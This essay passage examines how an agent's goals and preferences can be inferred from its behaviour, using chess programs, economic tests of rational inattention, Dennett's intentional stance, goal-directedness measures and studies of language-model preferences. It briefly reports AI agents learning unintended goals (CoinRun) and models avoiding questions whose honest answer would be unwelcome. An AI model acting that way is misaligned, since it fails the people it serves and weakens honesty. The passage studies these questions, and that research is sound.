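The improvement is small, but the inferred budgets make sense. They were larger for stronger players and for people who faced stronger opponents or had more time. However, the chess test assumed that everyone was trying to win and inferred only how much they searched, so it supports the claim that behaviour can reveal competence when the goal is known. It does not show that behaviour can reveal the goal as well.

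*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for inferring the goals of agents with limited search, even when they fail. The agents search up to a random budget, carry out the partial plan they have found, and then plan again. In one example, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key to get closer, without realising that it should have collected two other keys first, and gets stuck. The method still correctly infers that it wanted the blue gem. An observer who assumed that the agent planned perfectly could not explain why it had used the key.

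Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method compares possible goals from a set it starts with. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to make this set much larger by representing a person's intention in a demonstration as a short computer program, which can include subgoals, the order of the steps and limits on movement. The method then infers which program a robot planner with limited search would have turned into the observed actions. A larger set of possible goals can capture more of what people want, but it also gives the observer more ways to explain a mistake as something the person intended.

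### Where the errors occur

The maze with the two stars suggests a practical test. If limited search causes an agent's errors, they should occur mainly where the search is hard. If the agent has a different goal, it should depart from the supposed goal wherever the two goals conflict, including in easy cases.

Suppose a chess program keeps taking knights that it should leave alone, and we want to know why. We can set up two positions in which taking the knight gives the opponent a winning attack. The attack succeeds within two plies in one position and takes twelve in the other, but the knight is equally valuable in both. We then compare a program that aims to win but searches only six plies with one that aims to capture pieces and searches twenty.

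| | Attack succeeds within 2 plies | Attack succeeds within 12 plies |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win, searches 6 plies | Leaves the knight | Takes the knight |
| Wants pieces, searches 20 plies | Takes the knight | Takes the knight |

The first position separates the two programs because both can easily see the attack. The earlier test in which a program had to give up its queen for checkmate works the same way. We can also look at hard positions where no pieces are at stake. The program with the short search should make mistakes there too, whereas a desire for pieces gives no reason to expect mistakes in those positions.

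The test assumes that the program's goals do not vary with the difficulty of the search. Without that assumption, the behaviour would also perfectly fit a program that wants to win when the attack takes two plies and wants knights when it takes twelve, for the same reason that the greedy pair fits. But limited search predicts that the program's apparent goal will change when the attack is too deep for it to find, whereas the changing-goals explanation treats that match as a coincidence.

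*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention. It then searched for the rewards, degree of randomness and weight on future rewards that best explained the driving, assuming the driver noticed everything. In this scenario, even the best combination did not capture the driver's behaviour.

This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They allow any reward function, including one that rewards each individual movement of the steering wheel, while the driving study allowed only a restricted set of rewards. An observer who restricts the possible goals this way can find evidence that an agent is limited, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the restriction is reasonable.

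### Mistakes that could be worth making

Economists have approached the same problem through attention. A shopper who overlooks a cheaper product may be irrational, or may have sensibly decided that looking further was not worth the effort. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out which patterns of mistakes are consistent with an agent that weighs the effort of getting information against its benefits.

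Their test takes the agent's utilities as known and records how often the agent chooses each option in each state of the world. Suppose a chess player repeatedly has to decide whether to take a knight. The player should take it only if the attack that follows fails, which happens in half of the positions. A correct decision is worth 1 point in casual games and 10 in tournament games.

One of the conditions, "no improving action switches", requires the player to make good use of whatever they have learned. A player who is right only 40 per cent of the time when they take the knight violates it, because they would have done better to leave the knight in all those positions. Poor information alone could not explain this, since they could have improved the result without learning anything more.

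The other condition, "no improving attention cycles", concerns how the player divides attention between problems. Suppose they decide correctly in 90 per cent of casual games and 60 per cent of tournament games. Their average scores add up to:

(0.9 × 1) + (0.6 × 10) = 6.9

If they had paid as much attention in tournaments as they did in casual games, and the reverse, the total would have been:

(0.6 × 1) + (0.9 × 10) = 9.6

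The swap would have taken no more effort in total, because the player would have done the same two amounts of thinking in a different order. So the original pattern can't be optimal, however much effort attention takes. If the player had been right 60 per cent of the time in casual games and 90 per cent in tournaments, the swap would have made things worse, and the mistakes could have been a sensible way to save effort.

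The second condition resembles older tests of consumer choice. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) argues that this condition is a special case of the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which a shopper's purchases must satisfy for Afriat's method to find a utility function. In both cases, the observer checks whether a single explanation fits a whole set of choices.

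These conditions would exclude a reversed agent. If we scored a wrong decision as 1 and a right one as 0, a player who was usually right would do better by always choosing the opposite move, violating the first condition. But the conditions exclude this agent because they require agents to use their information well. Caplin and Dean can separate costly thinking from other mistakes because they assume a goal and a minimum of competence.

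The attention condition also applies only to agents that decide how much to think. In the running example, an outsider sets the chess program's search budget, so an unwise division of search time would reveal the outsider's mistake. The condition suits human players better, since they choose how long to think.

### Using bets to find out what an agent believes

It is harder to tell what an agent wants from its behaviour when its beliefs must be inferred from that behaviour too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far an AI system's past behaviour determines what it will do in new conditions. Because several models of the world may fit that behaviour, the paper looks for the range of actions the system might take rather than a single prediction.

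In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) propose using bets to find out what people believe. The person names a number q between 0 and 1, and then someone draws a random number r from the same range. If r is below q, the person bets on the event and wins $1 with probability 1 − r if the event happens. Otherwise, they bet against it and win $1 with probability r if the event does not happen.

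Suppose the person believes the event has probability P. A bet on it wins with probability P × (1 − r), and a bet against it wins with probability (1 − P) × r. The bet on the event is better exactly when P is greater than r. The person therefore does best by naming their true belief, q = P.

A human player in the running example could bet on whether an engine that plays A from this position will win a separate game, and do the same for B. After a brief look, the player puts the chance of winning at 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. After a longer look, they lower A to 0.1, keep B at 0.6, and switch from A to B in their own game. The bets show a change in beliefs, which explains the switch without any change in how much they want to win. If they had switched because they had come to value draws more, the move would have been the same, but their bets on winning would not have changed.

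The method assumes that the person wants money and that how much they want it does not depend on the event. The second assumption fails if they already have a stake in the event. An investor may value an extra dollar more if the stock market falls, so a bet on a fall may reflect a need for insurance rather than a belief that the market will fall. The same problem arises when a chess player who would receive prize money for winning bets on their own game, so it is better to ask them about a separate game.

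The reversed agent, who wants to lose money and is reliably wrong about how to do it, would place the same bets as someone who wants to win it. Köszegi and Rabin accept that no choice can prove their assumptions, but point out that standard economics needs such assumptions too. In an extreme example, a person who always chooses cake over a painful death might still be happiest if someone imposed the death without offering a choice. The person's choices can't rule this out, because no choice can reveal a preference about having none.

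Their main example is someone who bets on coin flips. Before any flips, she gives tails a probability of 0.5. After six heads in a row she raises it to 0.55, and after six tails in a row she lowers it to 0.45. She may enjoy betting on a change, but it is much more plausible that she mistakenly thinks a run of one side makes the other more likely.

Identifying this mistake makes it easier to learn what else she wants. Suppose that after six heads, she chooses to receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. If she thinks tails is more likely, she probably prefers blueberries. We could not infer this if we assumed that she makes no mistakes and only likes certain combinations of coin flips and prizes.

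Even when behaviour shows that someone has made a mistake, it may not show which mistake. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose to do so if she had to decide now, but who asks for it during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her preference. Or she may have wanted all along to do without and lacked the self-control once the pain began, in which case the earlier choice is the better guide. Köszegi and Rabin think that economists can look for further predictions that separate such explanations. For example, women who have given birth before should be less likely to underestimate the pain, so if they made the same plan and abandoned it just as often, that would favour the self-control explanation.

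## Preference as the best interpretation of behaviour

Even if we cannot prove what an agent wants from its behaviour, some accounts of its wants make more sense of that behaviour than others. Interpretationists hold that an agent has the preferences that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. An interpretationist who has found that interpretation therefore knows what the agent prefers, whereas a mentalist would still want to know whether a matching state exists inside the agent.

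### Dennett's stance and Lewis's Karl

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called one way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Chess players do this when they assume an opponent, human or machine, will take an undefended queen. Dennett contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

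In *Radical interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked what would determine the right interpretation of a man called Karl if we knew every physical fact about him but nothing about his mind. Two of the principles he proposed for getting from those facts to Karl's beliefs and desires are relevant here. The Rationalization Principle requires beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour rational, in the sense of maximising expected utility. The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and desire roughly what we would in his place, given shared ways of learning from experience and shared basic values.

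The reversed explanation of the chess program violates Rationalization. The greedy explanation satisfies it, but Charity counts against it because few of us would play chess with that goal. These principles are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs to infer preferences from behaviour.

The principle of charity also helps us interpret the capture of the knight. Anyone who looked only as far ahead as the short search would have thought the knight was free to take, so a charitable interpreter attributes to the program a desire to win and a false belief about A.

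### Goals that shorten a description

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a test that does not require us to imagine ourselves in the agent's place. He starts from a puzzle about Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. We can be confident that Kasparov will beat a weak player even though we cannot predict his moves. Because we believe he is strong, we expect the game to end in a position he has won, whichever moves lead to it.

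Yudkowsky suggests that if something has a goal, naming that goal and its power to achieve it should shorten our description of what happens, and that there must be no better description that leaves goals out. For example, if a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is already a complete description, and adding that the coin wants to land heads only makes it longer.

Suppose a player has 32 legal moves in every position. Specifying one of 32 equally likely moves takes 5 bits, since 2⁵ = 32. If we know the player is strong and trying to win, we might narrow each choice to 4 equally likely moves, which takes 2 bits. That saves 3 bits per move, or 120 bits over 40 moves. If it takes 60 bits to state the player's goal and strength, the full description of the game is 60 bits shorter.

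With a weaker player, the same goal might narrow each choice only to 16 moves, which saves 1 bit per move, or 40 bits in a game. Stating the goal and strength takes 60 bits, so one game would not justify attributing the goal, but two games would, because they save 80 bits.

### Comparing agents with devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's contrast into a calculation. They borrowed three of his examples. If we explain a falling stone by its wish to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics is the better explanation. For a thermostat, "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of numbers, so "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description.

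In their method, a device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent has a goal and takes the best action for it, except for some proportion of errors. The observer averages over many possible devices to find how probable device explanations make the observed behaviour, then does the same for agents with different goals and error rates. If both kinds of explanation start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives:

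P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

Here M is the average probability that each kind of explanation gives to the behaviour. The test used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent headed for one of the balloons. The table shows the negative logarithm of M, so a lower number means a better explanation.

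| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The direct route to the balloon was about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The long route was nearly twice as long as necessary, but it still favoured the agent explanation because the balloon was hard to reach. The method can therefore identify an agent's goal even when the agent pursues it badly.

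The calculation can also detect a change of goal. One object headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. As an explanation of this movement, an agent that could switch goals scored 30.3, a device 64.5 and an agent with a single fixed goal 92.1, where lower is better. For part of the journey, several balloons lay in the same direction, so the calculation could not identify the goal until the object entered a corridor leading to one of them.

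### How goal-directed is a mouse?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal predicts behaviour compared with random guessing. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given goal, they build a model of an agent at every level of competence, making it as random as that level allows. In a single decision, this gives the Boltzmann rule, with β as the level of competence. The measure uses whichever β predicts the behaviour best:

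MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log P(d) − log(1/n)]

Here d is the action the agent takes, P(d) is the probability the model assigned to it, and n is the number of actions available. For several decisions, the total is the sum of the terms.

In their example, a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best model also gives the cheese an 80 per cent chance, with β equal to log 2. Using natural logarithms:

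Average for the model = (0.8 × log 0.8) + (0.2 × log 0.2) = −0.50

Average for a random guess = log 0.5 = −0.69

MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0. But a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the best model can have a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative when β is negative would distinguish seeking from avoiding.

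They also tested an agent in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target area, the best possible policy scored lower, because more policies would now reach the target and success was weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score stayed high when they used the measure to find the best-fitting goal. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal of reaching only those squares explained its behaviour better. Similarly, a chess program that always took the quickest checkmate might fit "win quickly" better than "win".

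MEG rises with skill, but a later measure tries to separate goal-directedness from skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

Suppose random play never wins, and a program could win at most 40 per cent of its games with a short search and 80 per cent with a long one. If it reaches its limit both times, its goal-directedness score is 0.4/0.4 = 1 and then 0.8/0.8 = 1, so it wins twice as often without becoming more goal-directed. In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks such as building a tall tower from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. Most models did not use their abilities fully,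 often because they took too few measurements.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a measure closer to MEG, comparing a language-model agent's moves in a grid with the best possible moves. The proportion of best moves fell as the grids got larger and had more obstacles. From this kind of measure alone, an observer cannot tell whether an agent has less ability on a hard grid or is using less of the ability it has.

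### A preference that becomes more determinate

Suppose the chess program's goal is either to win or to capture pieces, and it evaluates the positions where its search stops by counting pieces. If every checkmate is at least five plies away, a three-ply search never reaches one, so the program compares only piece counts and would play the same move with either goal.

A mentalist can find the score for a win in the code and conclude that the program preferred winning all along. But an interpretationist who considers only what the program does in such positions, with that search, has no reason to choose between winning and capturing pieces as its goal, so on this account its preference is indeterminate. With a longer search, the program starts to decline captures that lead to checkmate against it, and winning becomes the better interpretation. Its preference has become more determinate, but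 it has not replaced one preference with another, nor did it have this determinate preference before.

Usually this is a matter of degree. Suppose an observer watches the program choose a move in 100 positions. In 90 of them, the same move is best for both winning and capturing pieces, at any search depth. In the other ten, capturing a piece loses the game, but a short search reveals this in only one. The observer starts with even odds on the two goals and expects the program to choose the best move for its goal 80 per cent of the time where the goals require different moves. Each winning move in those positions multiplies the odds in favour of the winning goal by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each capture divides them by 4.

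| | Positions where the goals recommend different moves | Moves played there | Odds in favour of winning as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short search | 1 | 1 winning move | 4 to 1 |
| Long search | 10 | 8 winning moves, 2 captures | 4,096 to 1 |

An observer could reach similar odds for the short search by watching about ten times as many positions. An interpretationist who considers everything the program would do at that budget will therefore find its preference fully indeterminate only if the goals of winning and keeping pieces never lead to different moves within its search. If they sometimes do, the weak program prefers winning to keeping pieces, but this preference affects its choice of move in few positions.

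It also matters which facts the interpreter may use. Lewis counted facts about how Karl would behave in other circumstances among the physical facts. If those circumstances include having more time to search, the interpreter can use the program's moves after a long search to interpret its moves after a short one. A preference for winning then best fits both sets of moves, and the preference was determinate from the start. Preferences therefore become more determinate with longer searches only if the interpreter considers the program separately at each length of search.

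An interpreter who considers both budgets together still has to compare two explanations, a change of goal and a change of strength. If the program wanted pieces and now wants to win, the interpreter must attribute two goals to it and a switch between them. The explanation that it wants to win and now searches further requires only one goal and a new search depth, and it also predicts which captures the program will give up. For the program that someone edited to count a draw as 0.5, a change of goal explains why it began to accept draws, while a greater search depth does not. An interpretationist can therefore distinguish the edit from the longer search without reading the code.

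### The blue-minimising robot

In a 2011 LessWrong post, Scott Alexander described a robot that is a test case for this approach. It moves forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser wherever the amount of blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching it would probably conclude that it wants to get rid of blue objects.

Alexander then puts the robot in two new situations. In the first, it fires at a blue hologram, which its laser cannot destroy, and does nothing about the projector. In the second, a lens over its camera inverts colours, and the robot fires at yellow objects and leaves the lens in place. An agent that was trying to minimise blue and could work out what had happened would not behave this way in either case, but the robot only follows its rule about the camera image.

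We could still attribute the goal to the robot by saying that it falsely believes the yellow objects are blue. The chess program also had a false belief when it took the knight, but we could predict from its limited search where it would make such mistakes, and that a longer search would correct many of them. A faster processor and a better laser would only help the robot destroy yellow objects more quickly. Adding the false belief makes our description of the robot longer without helping us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the rule about blue pixels.

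Before the hologram and the lens, the two explanations fitted about equally well, as they do for a thermostat. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has this weakness, since it scores behaviour in the conditions where the agent is observed, and a goal that predicts behaviour well there may predict it poorly elsewhere. They suggest that changing the conditions could help separate true goals from spurious ones.

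Some changes to a machine's options would reveal its goal. Suppose two machines paint everything blue, and then someone installs a button that alters people's brains so that everything looks blue to them. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other keeps painting. The first seems to want things to look blue to people, and the second may have no goal beyond painting. If a machine's behaviour includes what it would do if it had the button, the two already behaved differently before anyone installed it.

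### Who chooses the possible goals?

Each of these methods requires the observer to choose a set of possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if goals can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because some goal rewards exactly the actions it takes. They avoid this by using goals about something else, such as states of the environment. For chess, that could mean using only goals about the results of games.

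McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how little a system's behaviour narrows its interpretation without such limits. They allow any combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment that would make the behaviour optimal. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. A stone's behaviour, for example, is optimal if the stone is interpreted as believing that it will succeed whatever it does. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a policy is deterministic exactly when some combination of goal and beliefs makes it the only optimal policy.

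The program in the running example uses no random numbers, so a combination of this kind exists for the short search as well as the long one. If the interpreter may use any goal and any beliefs, the short search already has a perfect interpretation, and searching longer cannot improve the fit. The longer search makes the program's preference more determinate only if the interpreter must choose from a limited set of goals, such as winning and capturing pieces.

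Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their case is that the same behaviour fits goals described in more or less detail. A tennis player who wins may have wanted just to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. They argue that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context, and that a goal-directedness score measures how well a system fits an observer's model, not an underlying property of the system.

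Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. The networks only sorted data points into classes, so this is weak evidence about agents, but it shows that a difference in what systems were trained to do can be hard to find in their weights.

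Orseau and colleagues accept that their result depends on the observer's prior beliefs. Favouring shorter descriptions, based on length alone, does not remove this dependence. A fixed interpreter program can turn any description of an agent into a description of a device, so the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the length of that program. They suggest also counting the time needed to compute the behaviour, which reduces the problem but is also a choice about the prior.

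Dennett (1991) replied in *Real Patterns* that useful patterns are real. He holds that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than listing every detail, whether or not anyone can find that description. An illustration by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, reproduced on the website Geometry Matters, shows six increasingly noisy images, each 65 kilobytes uncompressed. The cleanest compresses to 1 kilobyte, a noisier one to 30, and the noisiest not at all. As long as everyone uses the same compression method, these sizes don't depend on anyone's opinion.

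According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett answered the philosopher Robert Nozick by arguing that an alien able to compute every physical cause would still miss something real if it never took the intentional stance. The alien could predict both of the chess program's moves from the electric currents in its processor. But it might not notice that a different program on a different machine, also trying to win, would give up the same capture after a longer search. Yudkowsky's test is more modest, because under it a mind that could predict everything mechanically would not need to mention goals.

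Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter standard, under which a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. This counts against far-fetched interpretations. Someone could write a program that translates the positions of a rolling stone into the moves of a chess game, but it would be about as long as a list of the moves.

These replies make it harder to dismiss the pattern of trying to win as an observer's invention, but a system can contain several real patterns. Suppose the stronger program usually wins a few extra pieces before it gives checkmate. "It wants to win" and "it wants to win by a large margin" may both shorten the description of its games. An observer who wants to predict its moves has a reason to include the margin, while one who needs only the results does not. The two observers could agree about what happened in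 every game and still disagree about whether the longer search gave the program a new preference.

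## Heuristics and trained models, where goal and search are mixed

The program in the running example compares chances of winning. Many chess programs have relied on a cruder measure, a count of the pieces. A pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and the program subtracts its opponent's total from its own. Suppose a program searches a few plies ahead, counts the pieces wherever it stops, and scores checkmate at 1,000, far more than all the pieces on the board are worth. In most positions its search never reaches checkmate, so it plays for the best count, and an observer could again suspect that it wants pieces. Its programmer would probably say that it wants to win and treats extra pieces as evidence that it is winning.

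### A queen worth losing and a pawn worth leaving

Suppose White's queen stands on an open file with a rook behind it. Black's king is on the back rank behind three unmoved pawns, and a single rook guards that rank. White's queen can take an undefended knight, or it can move to the back rank and give check. Black's only legal reply to the check is to take the queen with the rook. White's rook then takes Black's rook, which is checkmate.

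| Plies searched | Queen takes the knight | Queen gives check | Program plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 0 | Takes the knight |
| 2 | +3 | −9 | Takes the knight |
| 3 | +3 | 1,000 (checkmate) | Gives check |

The two-ply search stops just after White has lost the queen, so the program rejects the sacrifice. With one more ply, the search reaches the checkmate, and the program sacrifices the queen.

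A second program, the collector, differs only in having no special score for checkmate. It counts the pieces in final positions as it does everywhere else. With one or two plies, it plays exactly like the original. With three, its search finds that the sacrifice loses a queen and wins a rook, a change of −4, so it still takes the knight.

The count can also mislead. Two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king, because Black would run out of legal moves just before the mate, and stalemate is a draw. If Black still has a pawn, Black can move that instead, and in some positions White can then force checkmate. Taking the pawn raises White's count from 5 to 6, but White can no longer force mate. Suppose White needs nine plies to win the pawn and 25 to force mate.

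| Plies searched | Best result in sight | Original program | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing changes, +5 | Has no reason to go after the pawn | Has no reason to go after the pawn |
| 9 | Wins the pawn, +6 | Goes after the pawn | Goes after the pawn |
| 25 | Checkmate | Plays for checkmate | Goes after the pawn |

Searching nine plies instead of five makes the original program worse at winning, because the deeper search reveals a way to do the wrong thing. The program makes the same mistake at any depth between nine and 24 plies. An observer who watched it over that range would see extra computation bring in extra material and nothing else, and would have good reason to call it a collector of material.

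### An estimate gives way to results

Unlike a goal, an estimate stops mattering once the thing it estimates is known. If both programs can choose between two checkmates, only one of which keeps the queen, the original program is indifferent between them, while the collector chooses the one that keeps the queen.

The two readings therefore predict different behaviour as searches lengthen. In a longer search, more lines of play reach the end of the game, so the count decides fewer of the original program's moves, and with unlimited search it would decide none. The count decides all of the collector's moves at every depth, so a longer search only makes the collector better at gathering pieces. A very strong collector might promote all its pawns and avoid giving checkmate, since checkmate would end the game while there were still pieces to take.

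The earlier test of whether a program gives up its queen for checkmate also works for a program that values a bishop at 6 points and tries hard to keep its bishops.

Some programs fall in between. If checkmate scores only 2 and a knight scores 3, the three-ply search takes the knight, although it would choose checkmate over a pawn. The program's code assigns fixed values to both checkmate and material.

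The original program's liking for pieces looks like a derived preference, held because pieces help it to win. But a derived preference rests partly on a belief, and nothing in the code connects pieces with winning. The programmer had that belief. Suppose the programmer adds a line that converts the count m into a chance of winning:

Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−m/4))

The formula turns a count of +3 into 0.85 and a count of −9 into 0.006. If checkmate still outranks everything else, the program plays exactly as before, because the formula never changes which of two counts is higher. A mentalist who looks for a stored belief will find something like one only in the new version. It seems better to say, as a functionalist would, that the count was an estimate in both versions, because actual results such as checkmate override it in both.

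### What thinking leaves alone and training rewrites

A programmer can choose the piece values from experience or let a training procedure set them from game results. If training rewards winning, a bishop's value that starts at 6 will tend to drift towards whatever value best predicts wins. Results can correct the value, which is another sign that it is an estimate.

A neural network such as Leela Chess Zero's has no part labelled as the goal. Whatever functions as its goal is somewhere in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

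*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses "test-time scaling" for methods that improve a model's performance with extra computation, such as more attempts, more reasoning steps, deeper search or more checking, without changing its weights. The unchanged weights are some evidence that the goal stayed the same, as the unchanged code was for the chess program. The evidence is weaker here because nobody can identify which weights determine the goal, and the same weights can give one answer immediately and another after a page of reasoning.

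Further training can change a network's goal as well as its ability to pursue that goal. Suppose a network learns chess only from games in which the side with more pieces always won. Training equally rewards a network that plays to win and one that collects pieces, so it doesn't push either toward the other's goal. Then the trainers add games with sacrifices, and the network starts to give up its queen for checkmate. It may have learned to search further ahead or to rate positions better, or it may have stopped pursuing pieces as a goal. All three changes could happen in one update.

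Research on goal misgeneralisation in 2022 distinguished learning a skill from learning the intended goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin at the far end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so an observer watching the agent improve could not have told which it was getting better at. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind argued that an agent can learn an unintended goal even when its designers reward exactly what they want.

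### Do larger language models have steadier preferences?

Language models are neural networks that learn to continue text. Developers usually then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers can ask them to choose between almost any two things, which makes their preferences easy to record but hard to interpret.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 models with pairs from a set of 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about pairs in both orders, several times over, and fitted a utility to each outcome. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², so that:

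P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x's average is 0.8 higher than the other option's and each variance is 0.32, the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.32 + 0.32) = 0.8. The distance is then 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

More capable models made more decisive choices, and fitted utilities predicted those choices better. Preference cycles, which Houthakker's condition rules out, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

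Mazeika and colleagues also looked for something like derived preferences. They wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations lead to two possible endings with different probabilities. In larger models, the utility of a starting situation more closely matched the value of its likely endings. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. We would expect this if larger models are better at working out what a situation leads to, even if they rank the endings the same way.

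The fall in loops does not show a change of preference either. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three outcomes and answers each pair according to that ranking with probability p. The chance that its three answers form a loop is p(1 − p), which is 9 per cent at p = 0.9 and about 1 per cent at p = 0.99. A rise in reliability could therefore explain the steadier answers, as a rise in β could for the chess player. The study also compared separately trained networks rather than following one agent as it became stronger. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another more, and suggest that overlapping training text is the cause. That would be a real difference in what the models prefer, but it is also possible that all the models share a ranking and the smaller ones answer too noisily for it to be seen.

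Some of their results may depend on how they asked the questions. They inferred that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared lives in 11 countries using the same model. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose neutral in every comparison. The 2025 paper averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so it does not exactly repeat the earlier study, but it casts doubt on whether GPT-4o has a strong ranking of nationalities.

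A model that gives a neutral answer may still have a ranking. A chess program that rates two moves at 0.6001 and 0.6000 could fairly call them equal and still play the first one every time. Forced choices reveal such small differences but exaggerate their importance, while a neutral option hides them. A behaviourist who counts the question's format as part of the circumstances would say that the model has one preference in each format and that neither is the real one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a compromise for moral dilemmas. Models may answer "Equal" or "Depends", and the paper leaves those answers out of the ranking but reports how common they are.

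Khan and colleagues found that five leading models changed their answers when a question's format changed but its meaning did not. Reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. Mazeika and colleagues tried to cancel out such effects by swapping the order of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) states the underlying requirement that a model which is indifferent between two options, and has no bias towards a position, should give each label half the probability.

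A more demanding test changes the outcomes themselves. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reason that a model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer it if the first is improved. They took statements from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 of these sets after checking for ambiguity, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A set passes against an alternative only if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. For example, it fails if the fourth version wins 50 per cent of the time and the fifth wins 48 per cent.

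| GPT-5.4 model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns, so coherence did not increase steadily with size. The test is strict, since a tiny dip counts as much as a complete reversal. Even so, a utility function that fits a fixed list of choices may fail to predict the model's choices when one of the options improves. This weakens the case that larger models have settled preferences, but it does not show that any model's preferences changed.

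*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, which agrees better with Mazeika and colleagues than with Ajayi and colleagues. However, the studies measure different things, and a model can choose consistently between kinds of task while ranking improved outcomes inconsistently. As in the earlier work, more capable models could show stronger preferences because they were trained differently or because they choose more reliably.

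### A ranking that does not motivate

On the goal-based account, a preference has to direct what an agent does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether elicited rankings direct behaviour outside the questions that produced them.

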